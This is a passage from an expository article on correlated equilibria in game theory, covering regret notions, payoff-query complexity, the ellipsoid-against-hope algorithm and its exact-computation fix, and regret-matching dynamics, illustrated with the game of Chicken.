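# Finding Correlated Equilibria with Payoff Queries and Regret-Based Dynamics

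## Correlated equilibrium and payoff queries

In game theory, a correlated equilibrium is a way of coordinating self-interested players. A mediator draws a joint plan at random from a distribution that everyone knows, and privately recommends to each player their action in that plan. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player, knowing only their own recommendation, can gain by taking a different action while the others follow theirs. Robert Aumann introduced the concept in 1974. It generalises Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in economics, in which players randomise independently and none can gain by changing strategy alone. Many correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria.

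Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute. Linear programming quickly finds a correlated equilibrium for two players whose payoffs are listed in a table, whereas most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm finds Nash equilibria in general. With many players, an algorithm with a reasonable running time can read only a tiny part of the table. Fifty players with two actions each can play in about a thousand trillion ways, and the table lists a payoff for every player in each of them. If randomness and a small error are acceptable, learning procedures in which simulated players keep their regrets low need very few payoff look-ups. If the algorithm must be deterministic or exact, the number of look-ups grows exponentially with the number of players.

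### Chicken and the general definition

A finite game has n players, each with m actions. A pure strategy profile (or profile) assigns one action to each player, so the game has mⁿ profiles. At each profile a, player i receives a payoff uᵢ(a). Theorists usually rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, which doesn't change any player's preferences and gives an error of 0.01 the same meaning in every game.

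Chicken is the standard game for illustrating correlated equilibrium, and it is easier to follow with small whole-number payoffs. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can yield or dare. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields, for payoffs of (7, 2) or (2, 7). In the third, each driver independently yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 4⅔. Both drivers then dare, and get nothing, with probability 1/9.

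A mediator can prevent the crash by never drawing the cell where both players dare. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, puts probability 1/3 on each of the other three cells. If the row player is told to dare, the column player must be yielding, so daring gives 7 and yielding would give 6. If the row player is told to yield, the column player is equally likely to yield or dare, so yielding gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and daring would give (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. The game is symmetric, so the column player has no reason to disobey either, and the distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

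Each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. The two payoffs add up to 10 under the mediator but to 9, 9 and 9⅓ in the three Nash equilibria, so no lottery over those equilibria can give both drivers at least 5. The mediator must keep each driver's recommendation private, because a row player who knew that the column player would yield would dare, to get 7 instead of 6.

Aumann justified correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Suppose the players share a prior probability distribution over states of the world, where a state includes what everyone does, and in every state each player picks an action with the highest expected payoff given their own information. The distribution of their joint play is then a correlated equilibrium, even if no player knows what the others are doing.

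For the general definition, let x be a probability distribution over profiles. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except player i in the profile a, and define player i's gain from replacing action j with action k as

gᵢ(j→k) = Σ x(a) · [uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)],

where the sum runs over the profiles a in which player i plays j. The distribution x is a correlated equilibrium if gᵢ(j→k) ≤ 0 for every player i and every pair of actions j and k. The gain already includes the chance of hearing j. In Chicken, g(yield→dare) = ⅓(7 − 6) + ⅓(0 − 2) = −⅓, which is the loss of ½ from the comparison of 4 with 3.5, times the probability ⅔ of hearing "yield".

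These are n·m·(m − 1) inequalities, all linear in the probabilities x(a), so any average of correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. If the players' actions are independent under x, a recommendation gives a player no information about what the others will do, and the definition reduces to that of Nash equilibrium. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so it also has a correlated equilibrium.

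### Three kinds of regret

Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition, requiring only that no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action instead of following the mediator's recommendations. Goldberg and Roth (2013), in *Bounds for the Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria*, give a rock-paper-scissors example of a coarse correlated equilibrium that is not a correlated equilibrium. A win is worth 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0, and the mediator picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability and recommends the same one to both players. Players who follow the recommendations always tie and get ½. Committing to rock also gets ½ on average, because the opponent still plays all three equally often, and the same holds for paper and scissors. But a player who is told to play rock knows that the opponent was told the same, and so gains by switching to paper.

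Regret measures how much a player could have gained by deviating. Its three kinds differ in which deviations count.

| Regret | Deviation | Formula | Rock-paper-scissors example |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | always play one fixed action k | maxₖ Σⱼ g(j→k) | 0 |
| Internal | play k whenever j comes up, for one pair j, k | maxⱼ,ₖ g(j→k) | 1/6 |
| Swap | replace every action j by a substitute f(j) of its own | Σⱼ maxₖ g(j→k) | 1/2 |

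In the example, "rock" comes up one time in three, and playing paper instead turns a tie into a win, a gain of ⅓ × ½ = 1/6. Replacing paper with scissors and scissors with rock as well triples the gain to ½. The swap formula adds up m separate maxima because a player may choose the substitute for each action independently. In all three formulas k may equal j, which leaves that action unchanged and gains 0. Names for these kinds of regret vary. In the review article *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) calls external regret "best-in-hindsight" regret and gives "internal" as another name for swap regret.

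A distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has positive external regret. It is a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has positive internal regret. This is equivalent to zero swap regret, because swap regret is a sum of gains that are then all zero or less. The word "regret" comes from repeated play. If players repeat a game for T rounds, and x gives weight 1/T to the profile of each round, then the regrets of x are the players' average regrets over those rounds, which links learning procedures to equilibria.

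With two actions per player, coarse correlated equilibrium and correlated equilibrium coincide. Call the actions 0 and 1. A player who commits to 1 changes their play only when the recommendation is 0, so the total gain from committing is g(0→1), which the definition of correlated equilibrium bounds. Likewise, committing to 0 gains g(1→0). Many hardness proofs concern two-action games, so they also apply to the coarse problem, even though it looks easier.

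### Two meanings of "approximate"

When the inequalities are allowed to fail by a small ε > 0, there are two definitions. The pairwise version requires gᵢ(j→k) ≤ ε for every pair, so internal regret is at most ε. The swap version requires that no replacement rule gain more than ε in total, so swap regret is at most ε. The two agree at ε = 0, but for ε > 0 the swap version is stricter by a factor of up to m.

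Ganor and Karthik C. S. (2017), in *Communication Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium in Two-Player Games*, give short proofs of a lower and an upper bound on swap regret in terms of internal regret. Replacing j with k and leaving every other action unchanged is itself a replacement rule, so internal regret never exceeds swap regret. Swap regret is a sum of m gains, none larger than the internal regret, so it is at most m times internal regret.

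When players have many actions, the pairwise version is trivial to satisfy. If every player independently picks uniformly at random from their m actions, each action is played with probability 1/m, and replacing it gains at most 1 when it is played, so every g(j→k) is at most 1/m. Once m ≥ 1/ε, uniform play passes the pairwise test in every game, and an algorithm could output it without querying any payoffs. For example, suppose that one of a player's hundred actions always pays 1 and the other ninety-nine always pay 0. Uniform play earns only 0.01 on average, but replacing any single action gains at most 0.01, so it passes the pairwise test with ε = 0.01. The player's swap regret and external regret are both 0.99, so a distribution can pass the pairwise test and still be far from even a coarse correlated equilibrium.

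Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria*, make the same objection with a smaller distribution. They number the actions and take k equally likely profiles in which all players choose the same number, for any k between 1/ε and m. They adopt the swap version for this reason, and Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*. An unqualified ε-approximate correlated equilibrium is therefore a distribution under which every player's swap regret is at most ε. For an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, the bound applies to external regret.

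In two-action games, the choice between external and swap regret changes the approximation by at most a factor of 2. External regret is the larger of g(0→1) and g(1→0), so if it is at most ε, neither gain exceeds ε. Swap regret is the sum of the two gains, counting a negative gain as 0 because the player can keep that action, so it is at most 2ε. An ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore a 2ε-approximate correlated equilibrium, as Goldberg and Roth note. The factor of 2 can occur, for example when a player earns 1 for matching an opponent's action and 0 otherwise, and a mediator recommends each of the two mismatches half the time. Committing to one action then gains ½, while reversing every recommendation gains 1.

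### Looking up payoffs

The payoff table of a game has n·mⁿ entries, one for each player at each profile. *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Hart and Nisan, 2013) treats this table as a black box. In each payoff query, or pure query, an algorithm submits a profile v and receives all n payoffs u₁(v), …, uₙ(v). Queries are adaptive, meaning that the algorithm may choose each profile based on all earlier answers. At the end, it must list the profiles that have positive probability in its output distribution, called the support, along with their probabilities. The algorithm is measured by the number of queries plus the size of the support, in the worst case over all games.

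The complexity measure does not count computation between queries, so the lower bounds hold even for algorithms with unlimited computing power. The upper bounds do not rely on unlimited computation, because the regret-based algorithms do the rest of their work in modest time. The measure includes the size of the output distribution's support because a distribution spread over exponentially many profiles would be nearly impossible to check with payoff queries, even if its description were as short as "everyone tosses a fair coin".

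A mixed query returns the expected payoffs when each player randomises independently with given probabilities, so it can reveal far more than a pure query. To compute exactly what one player expects when everybody plays uniformly at random, an algorithm needs mⁿ pure queries but only one mixed query. With mixed queries, a deterministic algorithm can find an exact correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in n and m. Babichenko and Barman (2013), in *Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium*, nevertheless regard pure queries as the better model for games in general, because a black box that averages over exponentially many outcomes is a strong assumption. Also, people who play an unfamiliar game repeatedly observe the payoffs of the profile that occurred, even when they chose their actions at random.

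A deterministic algorithm always makes the same next query after seeing the same answers, so one can construct a game that defeats it. A randomised algorithm may toss coins, and Hart and Nisan define it formally as a probability distribution over deterministic algorithms. It solves the problem if, for every game, its output is correct with probability at least ½. Its query complexity is the expected number of queries it makes, over the coin tosses, on the worst game.

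The notation f(n) = O(g(n)) means that, for some constant c > 0, f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for all n, and f(n) = Ω(g(n)) means the same with ≥ in place of ≤. A quantity that is 2^Ω(n) is therefore at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. If c were 1/10, this lower bound would double with every ten additional players and grow about a thousandfold with every hundred.

### Checking is cheap

Suppose an algorithm proposes a distribution with a support of k profiles. Checking it requires the payoff of each player's m actions at each of these profiles, with the other players' actions held fixed, which is at most n·m·k payoffs. To get them, one queries each profile in the support and the n(m − 1) profiles that differ from it in one player's action, for a total of at most k(1 + n(m − 1)) queries. These payoffs determine all the gains g(j→k), and the gains determine every regret exactly. One doesn't have to go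 through all mᵐ replacement rules, because the best substitute for each action can be found separately. With fifty players, two actions and a support of 1,000 profiles, 51,000 queries are enough to check the distribution exactly, although the game's full table has more than 5 × 10¹⁶ entries.

Every game also has an exact correlated equilibrium whose support is at most of order n·m², which follows from the linear inequalities that define correlated equilibria. So every game has a solution that one could write down and verify with polynomially many queries, and any difficulty lies in finding it. Because verification takes only polynomially many queries, a success probability of ½ is enough. One can rerun the randomised algorithm until its output passes the check, which takes at most two runs on average.

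Most problems that an algorithm can solve after reading a tiny part of the input have exact answers that are hard to check. Hart and Nisan give the example of estimating the fraction of ones in a long string of zeros and ones. A random sample of order 1/ε² entries gives the answer to within ε with high probability, however long the string, but confirming that exactly half the entries are ones means reading essentially the whole string. Exact and deterministic methods that read only a small part of the string are ruled out from the start. An exact correlated equilibrium can be checked with few queries, so it was a real possibility that a cleverer algorithm could do without randomness or without error.

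### The four cases

For two-action games, with ε fixed and small, the known bounds on the number of queries are as follows.

| | Randomised | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| **Approximate** | O(n log n) from regret-based dynamics (Hart and Nisan), later O(log n) (Goldberg and Roth) | 2^Ω(n) (Hart and Nisan) |
| **Exact** | 2^Ω(n), counting the support (Hart and Nisan) | at least 2ⁿ/(n² + 1) (Babichenko and Barman) |

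The top row is informative only when the error ε is small enough. At ε = ½ a two-action game needs no queries, because under uniform independent play a player already takes the better action half the time and can gain at most ½ by always taking it. Goldberg and Roth show that for any fixed ε below ½ the number of queries a randomised algorithm needs grows like log n, so ½ is a sharp threshold. The lower bound for randomised algorithms that find exact equilibria relies on games whose payoffs are whole numbers with on the order of n binary digits. Hart and Nisan left open whether exact equilibria remain hard for randomised algorithms to find when every payoff is 0 or 1.

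## The linear program, and exact computation with mixed-strategy queries

Finding a correlated equilibrium is a linear programming problem. The unknowns are the mⁿ probabilities x(a), which must be nonnegative, sum to 1 and satisfy the inequalities gᵢ(j→k) ≤ 0. A game with two actions per player has 2ⁿ unknowns but, besides nonnegativity, only 2n + 1 constraints. With fifty players, that is about 10¹⁵ unknowns and 101 constraints.

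Every game has a correlated equilibrium with small support because the number of constraints is small. If the support of a correlated equilibrium contains more profiles than there are constraints, one can shift probability among those profiles without changing any of the constrained quantities, because there are more probabilities to adjust than quantities to preserve. One can continue the shift in the same direction until the probability of some profile reaches zero. The gains don't change, so the result is still a correlated equilibrium, with a smaller support. Repeating this leaves at most 1 + n·m·(m − 1) profiles, or 101 for fifty players with two actions. The argument doesn't help an algorithm find an equilibrium, because it starts from one.

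### Why few constraints are not enough

One might hope that a program with so few constraints is easy to solve from a few look-ups. Hart and Nisan show that this is false for linear programs in general. Their example has N unknowns, none of them negative, and two constraints:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N = 1.

An algorithm can look up the coefficients a₁, …, a_N one at a time. Suppose that one of them, aₖ, equals 1 and all the others equal −3. If the first sum may fall short of zero by ε, a solution must satisfy xₖ − 3(1 − xₖ) ≥ −ε, so xₖ is at least (3 − ε)/4. For ε = ½ this is 5/8, so any approximate solution puts most of its weight on k, and an algorithm that outputs one has found k. If k is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, even a randomised search has to look through about half of the list on average. In a game with n players and two actions each, N =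 2ⁿ, so the number of lookups is exponential in the number of players.

One look-up at k is enough to check that xₖ = 1 solves this program. So the ease of verifying correlated equilibria can't be the whole reason regret-based dynamics find them with few queries. Some property of the coefficients of the correlated equilibrium program must matter too.

One difference is that, with two actions, a player's gain from switching at one profile equals their loss from switching back at the neighboring profile, where only their own action differs. The gains therefore sum to zero over all profiles, unlike the entries in a list of −3s with a single 1.

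### The auxiliary game

Hart and Schmeidler's *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (1989) gives an elementary proof that every finite game has a correlated equilibrium. The usual proof uses Nash's theorem, but theirs needs only linear duality, and it extends to some infinite games that have no Nash equilibrium.

The proof uses an auxiliary zero-sum game between a mediator and a "deviator". The mediator picks a profile a of the original game, and the deviator picks a player i and two of that player's actions, j and k. If player i plays j in a, the deviator's payoff is what player i would gain by playing k instead, uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a). Otherwise it is zero. If the mediator draws a from a distribution x, the deviator's expected payoff is gᵢ(j→k). So x is a correlated equilibrium exactly when this expected payoff is at most zero for every choice of i, j and k.

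By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of moves in such a game doesn't matter. If the mediator can hold the deviator to zero after seeing the deviator's mixed strategy, then some single distribution holds the deviator to zero whatever strategy the deviator plays. So it is enough to find a good reply to a known strategy, which is much easier than guarding against every strategy at once.

Let yᵢ(j→k) be the probability that the deviator picks player i and the switch from j to k. The mediator replies with a product distribution, in which each player i independently plays action j with some probability pᵢ(j). The deviator's expected winnings are then a sum with one part for each player. In player i's part, the payoff uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ) appears with the coefficient

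Σₖ pᵢ(k)·yᵢ(k→j) − pᵢ(j)·Σₖ yᵢ(j→k),

times the probability that the other players play a₋ᵢ. The first sum is the rate at which the deviator's switches carry player i into action j, and the second term is the rate at which they carry player i out of it. If the two rates are equal for every action, all the payoffs cancel and the deviator wins exactly 0.

Probabilities that balance the flows always exist. The weights yᵢ describe a Markov chain on the player's actions, which jumps from j to k with probability yᵢ(j→k) and otherwise stays at j. Every Markov chain with finitely many states has a stationary distribution, one that a further jump leaves unchanged, and the mediator uses such a distribution as pᵢ. Von Stengel, in *Correlated Equilibria*, describes this as neutralising a deviation plan. A player who follows the plan still plays each action with the same probability as before, and the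 opponents' actions are independent of the player's, so the player's expected payoff stays the same.

In Chicken, suppose the deviator puts weight 0.3 on the row player's switch from yielding to daring and 0.1 on the reverse switch. The row player then yields with probability ¼ and dares with probability ¾, because ¼ × 0.3 = ¾ × 0.1. For each action of the column player, let Δ be the change in the row player's payoff from daring instead of yielding. The deviator wins 0.075Δ from the first switch and loses 0.075Δ from the second.

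The reply is simpler for coarse correlated equilibrium, a case that *Computation of exact equilibria* (Farina, 2024) works through. The deviator picks a player and one fixed action for that player. The mediator has each player draw an action with probabilities proportional to the deviator's weights on that player's actions. A deviation then replaces a player's draw with another independent draw from the same distribution, so the expected gain is zero.

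The mediator's reply depends on the deviator's weights but not on the payoffs, and each player's part of it depends only on that player's own weights. Hart and Nisan point to this special structure, in which the dual of the correlated equilibrium program, whose unknowns are the weights y, splits into n separate m × m problems, one for each player. They link it to uncoupled learning, in which a player's rule doesn't depend on the other players' payoff functions. They leave open why the structure helps randomised algorithms find approximate equilibria with few pure queries but doesn't help exact or deterministic algorithms.

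A product distribution that neutralises one set of weights may lose to another, so none of these replies has to be an equilibrium. The distribution that the minimax theorem guarantees is in general a mixture of many products, and this mixing correlates the players' actions.

### Ellipsoid against hope

In 2008 Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, turned the existence proof into an algorithm that computes the mixture. For given weights y, let

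G(a) = Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢ(aᵢ→k)·[uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)]

be the deviator's total weighted gain at the profile a. A solution of the dual program is a set of nonnegative weights, no longer required to add up to 1, for which G(a) ≥ 1 at every profile. No such weights exist. The stationary reply gives G an average of 0, and numbers that are all at least 1 can't average 0.

The dual has only n·m·(m − 1) unknowns but mⁿ inequalities, and the ellipsoid method can handle programs of this kind. The method maintains an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of unknowns, which starts large enough to contain part of the solution set if there is one. In each round it checks whether the ellipsoid's centre violates an inequality. If so, all solutions lie on one side of the centre, and the method encloses that half of the ellipsoid in a new ellipsoid of smaller volume. The method doesn't need to read every inequality,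 only to call a subroutine, the separation oracle, that produces one violated inequality for any given centre. Once the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution set, the method reports that there is no solution.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden run the ellipsoid method on the dual even though they know the dual has no solution, which is why they call the algorithm "ellipsoid against hope".

1. Take the centre y of the current ellipsoid. If one of its weights is negative, cut there and go to the next round.
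2. For each player, compute the stationary distribution of the Markov chain that yᵢ describes. Together these form a product distribution p.
3. Average the inequalities G(a) ≥ 1, weighting each profile by p(a). Any solution of the dual would satisfy this averaged inequality, but at y its left side is 0, so it serves as the cut.

After some number L of rounds, polynomial in n and m, the method reports that the dual has no solution. This was already known, but the run also produces L averaged inequalities, which should have no common solution even without the other dual constraints. If they do not, linear programming duality gives weights α₁, …, α_L for which the mixture of the L product distributions is a correlated equilibrium. Finding the weights takes one more linear program, with L unknowns and n·m·(m − 1) constraints, which is small enough to solve directly. The mediator then draws one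 of the L products with these weights and draws each player's recommended action independently from it.

### Where the mixed queries come in

Step 2 uses no payoffs. They enter in step 3 and in the final program, where the coefficient of yᵢ(j→k) is

pᵢ(j)·[Uᵢ(k) − Uᵢ(j)],

and Uᵢ(k) is player i's expected payoff from playing k while everyone else randomises according to p. One mixed query gives one such Uᵢ(k), so a round costs at most n·m mixed queries, or 100 for fifty players with two actions.

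Replacing one mixed query exactly can take all mⁿ pure queries, because the payoff at a single skipped profile can change the average. Random sampling would only estimate the average, making the algorithm both randomised and approximate.

### A flaw in the arithmetic

Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2010) showed in *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* that the L averaged inequalities don't always contradict one another. The ellipsoid method can prove that a system has no solution only if the starting ball is large enough and the final volume small enough, and both thresholds depend on how many digits the coefficients have. The dual's coefficients are differences between payoffs. Averaging multiplies these by probabilities, which produces coefficients with many more digits. So the run proves that the full dual has no solution, but the averaged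 inequalities may still have solutions far outside the starting ball. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden anticipated this problem and rounded the probabilities, but that isn't enough, because a larger ball requires finer rounding, which lengthens the coefficients and so requires a still larger ball.

A three-player game shows that the algorithm can fail, not only the proof. Each player picks 0 or 1, and all three receive a payoff equal to the number of players who picked 1, except that everyone gets 0 if all three did. The game is symmetric, so if the algorithm starts from a symmetric ball, every product distribution it produces has all three players using the same probabilities. If each player picks 1 with probability q, picking 0 earns 2q on average and picking 1 earns 1 + 2q − 3q², which are equal when q = 1/√3, about 0.577. Stein and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution is the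 game's only correlated equilibrium that mixes symmetric product distributions. Since 1/√3 is irrational, an algorithm that computes with fractions can't output it. Yet the game has simple equilibria, such as two players picking 1 and the third picking 0, where everyone gets 2 and anyone who switches gets less.

The approximate version of the algorithm can be repaired. Stein and colleagues put explicit bounds on the dual's unknowns and obtain an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game's description and in log(1/ε). Halving the error then adds modest work. Learning procedures are much slower at high precision. Farina notes that the error of most of them falls like 1/√T over T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Stein and colleagues later withdrew their paper, but Papadimitriou and Roughgarden acknowledged the flaw in an addendum to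 their own.

### Cutting with one profile at a time

Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, avoid the problem by cutting with a single dual inequality, G(a) ≥ 1 for one profile a, instead of an average of these inequalities. A suitable profile always exists, because if G averages 0 under p, then G(a) ≤ 0 for some a. The difficulty is finding such a profile among the mⁿ profiles.

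The algorithm fixes the players' actions one at a time. For the first player, it tries each action while the others still randomise according to p, and computes the average of G in each case. The overall average of 0 is a weighted average of these m numbers, so at least one of them is 0 or less, and the algorithm fixes the corresponding action. It then does the same for the second player, with the first player's action held fixed, and so on. After the last player, it has a pure profile at which G is at most 0. This is the method of conditional probabilities. Each trial takes at most n·m mixed queries and there are at most n·m trials, so a round uses at most (n·m)² mixed queries.

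Chicken again makes a small example. If the deviator puts weight 1 on each of the four possible switches, then G is 2 when both drivers yield, −3 when exactly one of them dares, and 4 when both dare. The stationary distributions are fifty-fifty, and the four values average 0. If the row player yields, the average becomes (2 − 3)/2 = −½, so the algorithm fixes "yield". If the column player then dares, G is −3, so the algorithm fixes "dare". The inequality for this profile is

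−2·y_row(yield→dare) − 1·y_column(dare→yield) ≥ 1,

which no nonnegative weights can satisfy. One profile is enough here, and always recommending it is a correlated equilibrium. It is also one of the game's two pure Nash equilibria.

In larger games the algorithm collects many profiles. Because every cut is one of the dual's original inequalities, its coefficients have no extra digits, and a starting ball valid for the full dual is also valid for the collected inequalities. A method based on shrinking volumes can't distinguish an empty solution set from a flat one with zero volume. Jiang and Leyton-Brown therefore require G(a) ≥ ρ for some ρ slightly above 1, and prove that the collected inequalities then have no solution. The algorithm finishes by solving the correlated equilibrium program restricted to the collected profiles. Its output is an exact correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities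 and a support of at most 1 + n·m·(m − 1) profiles. It succeeds on the three-player game because fixing the players one after another breaks the symmetry.

Polynomial time is a weak guarantee here. The proof bounds the number of rounds by roughly 35·K⁶·ln u, where K = n·m² and u is the largest payoff when all payoffs are whole numbers. For fifty players with two actions each, the bound is more than 2 × 10¹⁵ rounds, which exceeds the number of profiles in the game. Doubling the number of players to one hundred multiplies the bound by 64 and the number of profiles by about 10¹⁵, so in larger games the bound is far below the number of profiles. Jiang and Leyton-Brown note that their estimates can be improved and that they wanted only to prove a polynomial bound.

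With only pure queries, the hard step is finding a profile with G(a) ≤ 0. In a two-action game with all weights equal to 1, G can average 0 while being 1 at every profile except one, where it is 1 − 2ⁿ, though this requires payoffs that span an exponentially wide range. That one profile corresponds to the single good coefficient in Hart and Nisan's linear program. Babichenko and Barman show that finding an exact correlated equilibrium with pure queries is equivalent to solving this search problem for arbitrary weights, and they use the all-ones weights to prove their exponential lower bound for deterministic algorithms.

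### Games in which mixed queries are cheap

Many large games have short descriptions from which one can calculate expected payoffs directly. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden call this the polynomial expectation property. The algorithm also requires the numbers of players and actions to be at most polynomial in the length of the description. Four of their classes of games illustrate the calculation.

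| Class | What a player's payoff depends on | How to compute its expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical games | the actions of the player's neighbours in a network | sum over the neighbours' joint actions and ignore everyone else |
| Polymatrix games | separate two-player games against every other player, added up | add the expected payoffs of the two-player games |
| Congestion games | how many players use each resource that the player chose | work out the distribution of the number of users, adding one player at a time |
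| Symmetric games | the player's own action and how many others choose each action | work out the distribution of these counts in a similar way |

These games can take far fewer numbers to write down than a full payoff table. With fifty players and two actions, a polymatrix game consists of 1,225 two-player games and takes 9,800 numbers, while a symmetric game takes only 100. The same method covers several related classes, including scheduling, facility location and network design games. Jiang and Leyton-Brown add action-graph games, a format that unifies many of the others.

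The algorithm finds a correlated equilibrium but gives no control over which one. Finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in most of these classes, with symmetric games an exception. Maximizing total payoff changes the dual, because the right-hand side of each inequality now depends on the total payoff at its profile. Even when all the weights are 0, the separation oracle would have to determine whether any profile has a total payoff above a given threshold, and the stationary distribution doesn't help with this.

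Mixed queries are also easy to simulate when each player knows their own payoff function and the players can communicate. In a procedure that Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proposed in 2010, a central coordinator runs the ellipsoid-against-hope algorithm and sends each product distribution to the players, who reply with their own expected payoffs. With Jiang and Leyton-Brown's correction, the procedure finds an exact correlated equilibrium using polynomially many bits of communication.

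### Beyond the payoff table

The dual has an unknown for every pair of actions, so the method becomes impractical when players have exponentially many strategies. This is normal in extensive-form games, where players move step by step through a tree, often with hidden information, as in poker. A pure strategy in such a game specifies a move for every situation the player may face. With thirty situations and two moves in each, a player has about a billion strategies.

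One way around this is to use a different equilibrium concept, the extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator reveals each recommended move only when the player reaches the situation where it applies. Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel adapted the ellipsoid against hope algorithm to this concept in 2008, and Jiang and Leyton-Brown made the adapted algorithm exact.

The original concept, in which the mediator recommends an entire strategy before play begins, has been much harder to settle. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, show that if players never forget what they knew or did, the problem is in PPAD, the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game given by its table. Without using the dual, their algorithm computes a very accurate approximate Nash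 equilibrium, thins out its support, and solves a linear program for exact probabilities on the remaining profiles. For a tree with N endpoints, at most 1 + N(N − 1) profiles remain. They also prove that the problem is as hard as any in PPAD, even with two players, if the support must stay below certain bounds quadratic in the size of the game. They have no hardness result without a limit on the support, so a polynomial-time algorithm is still possible.

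*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies concave games, in which each player chooses a point with d coordinates from a convex set and has a payoff that is concave in that choice. Even with two players, it is PPAD-hard to find an approximate correlated equilibrium whose support is polynomial in d and whose error shrinks like a suitable power of 1/d. In the query model, any randomised algorithm that succeeds with probability at least 2/3 needs 2^Ω(d/log d) payoff queries. Randomness and approximation together are therefore not enough in these games, although they suffice when the actions fit in a short list. The ellipsoid approach still works if one considers only deviations that are linear functions of the recommended point, with running time polynomial in d and log(1/ε).

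## How low regret leads play to correlated equilibrium

The ellipsoid method computes an equilibrium centrally, from expected payoffs that cover the whole game. In regret-based dynamics, each player instead plays the game repeatedly and adjusts based on what they would have earned by acting differently. If every player's regret becomes small, the history of their play is an approximate correlated equilibrium, even though no player aims for one or needs to know what one is.

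### The record of play

Suppose the players play for T rounds, and let aᵗ be the profile in round t. Player i's average regret for the pair j, k is

rᵢ(j→k) = (1/T) Σ [uᵢ(k, aᵗ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵗ)],

where the sum runs over the rounds t in which player i played j. It is the extra payoff per round that player i would have earned by playing k every time they played j, if the others had still done what they did.

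The record of play, or empirical distribution, is the distribution x that gives each profile the fraction of the T rounds in which it occurred. A profile a therefore accounts for T·x(a) rounds. If player i plays j in a, each of those rounds adds the same amount to the sum, uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a). Adding up profile by profile instead of round by round gives

rᵢ(j→k) = Σ x(a)·[uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)] = gᵢ(j→k),

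which is the gain in the definition of correlated equilibrium. The equality is exact and holds for any sequence of profiles, whether the players chose them by a learning rule or by accident.

If every player's average internal regret is at most ε, the record of play therefore passes the pairwise test with error ε. If every player's average swap regret is at most ε, the record is an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium, and if the same bound holds for average external regret, it is an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell prove the corresponding result for infinite play, that the record converges to the set of correlated equilibria if and only if all the internal regrets converge to zero.

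A mediator could draw one of the T past rounds at random and tell each player the action they played in it. The shared history is what correlates these actions. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) note in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* that players may randomise independently within every round, but the average of many independent distributions need not be independent. For example, if only the row player dares in half the rounds of Chicken and only the column player dares in the other half, the record is a perfectly correlated lottery over two outcomes.

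### Regret matching

The identity doesn't show how a player can keep their regret low. Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching procedure is one of the simplest ways to do this. After each round, every player does the following.

1. For each pair of different actions j and k, compute the average regret r(j→k) so far, and replace it with 0 if it is negative. Call the result R(j→k). These m(m − 1) numbers form the regret matrix.
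2. Let j be the action just played. In the next round, switch to each other action k with probability R(j→k)/μ.
3. With the remaining probability, play j again.

The constant μ measures inertia and stays the same throughout. It must be large enough that the switching probabilities always add up to less than 1. Any μ above (m − 1) times the largest payoff change a player can cause by changing their own action is large enough, so μ = m works for payoffs between 0 and 1. The first action is arbitrary.

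The main theorem is that if all players follow this procedure, the record of play converges with probability 1 to the set of correlated equilibria. Each player needs to know their own payoff function and the others' past actions, but not the others' payoffs, so the dynamics are uncoupled.

Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* gives a variant that needs even less information. Players know only their own actions and the payoffs they have received, and may not even know how many others are playing. A player can't see what k would have earned in the rounds when they played j, so they estimate it from the rounds when they played k, multiplying each payoff by the ratio of their probability of choosing j to their probability of choosing k in that round. The limit points of the record are still correlated equilibria.

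### Six rounds of Chicken

In the Chicken game with payoffs from 0 to 7, a driver who switches from yielding to daring gains 1 if the other driver yields and loses 2 if the other driver dares. Switching from daring to yielding has the opposite effect. The largest change is 2, so any μ above 2 works, and μ = 4 keeps the arithmetic easy. The table follows one possible run that starts with a crash. The four middle columns list total gains so far, and dividing them by the number of rounds gives the average regrets.

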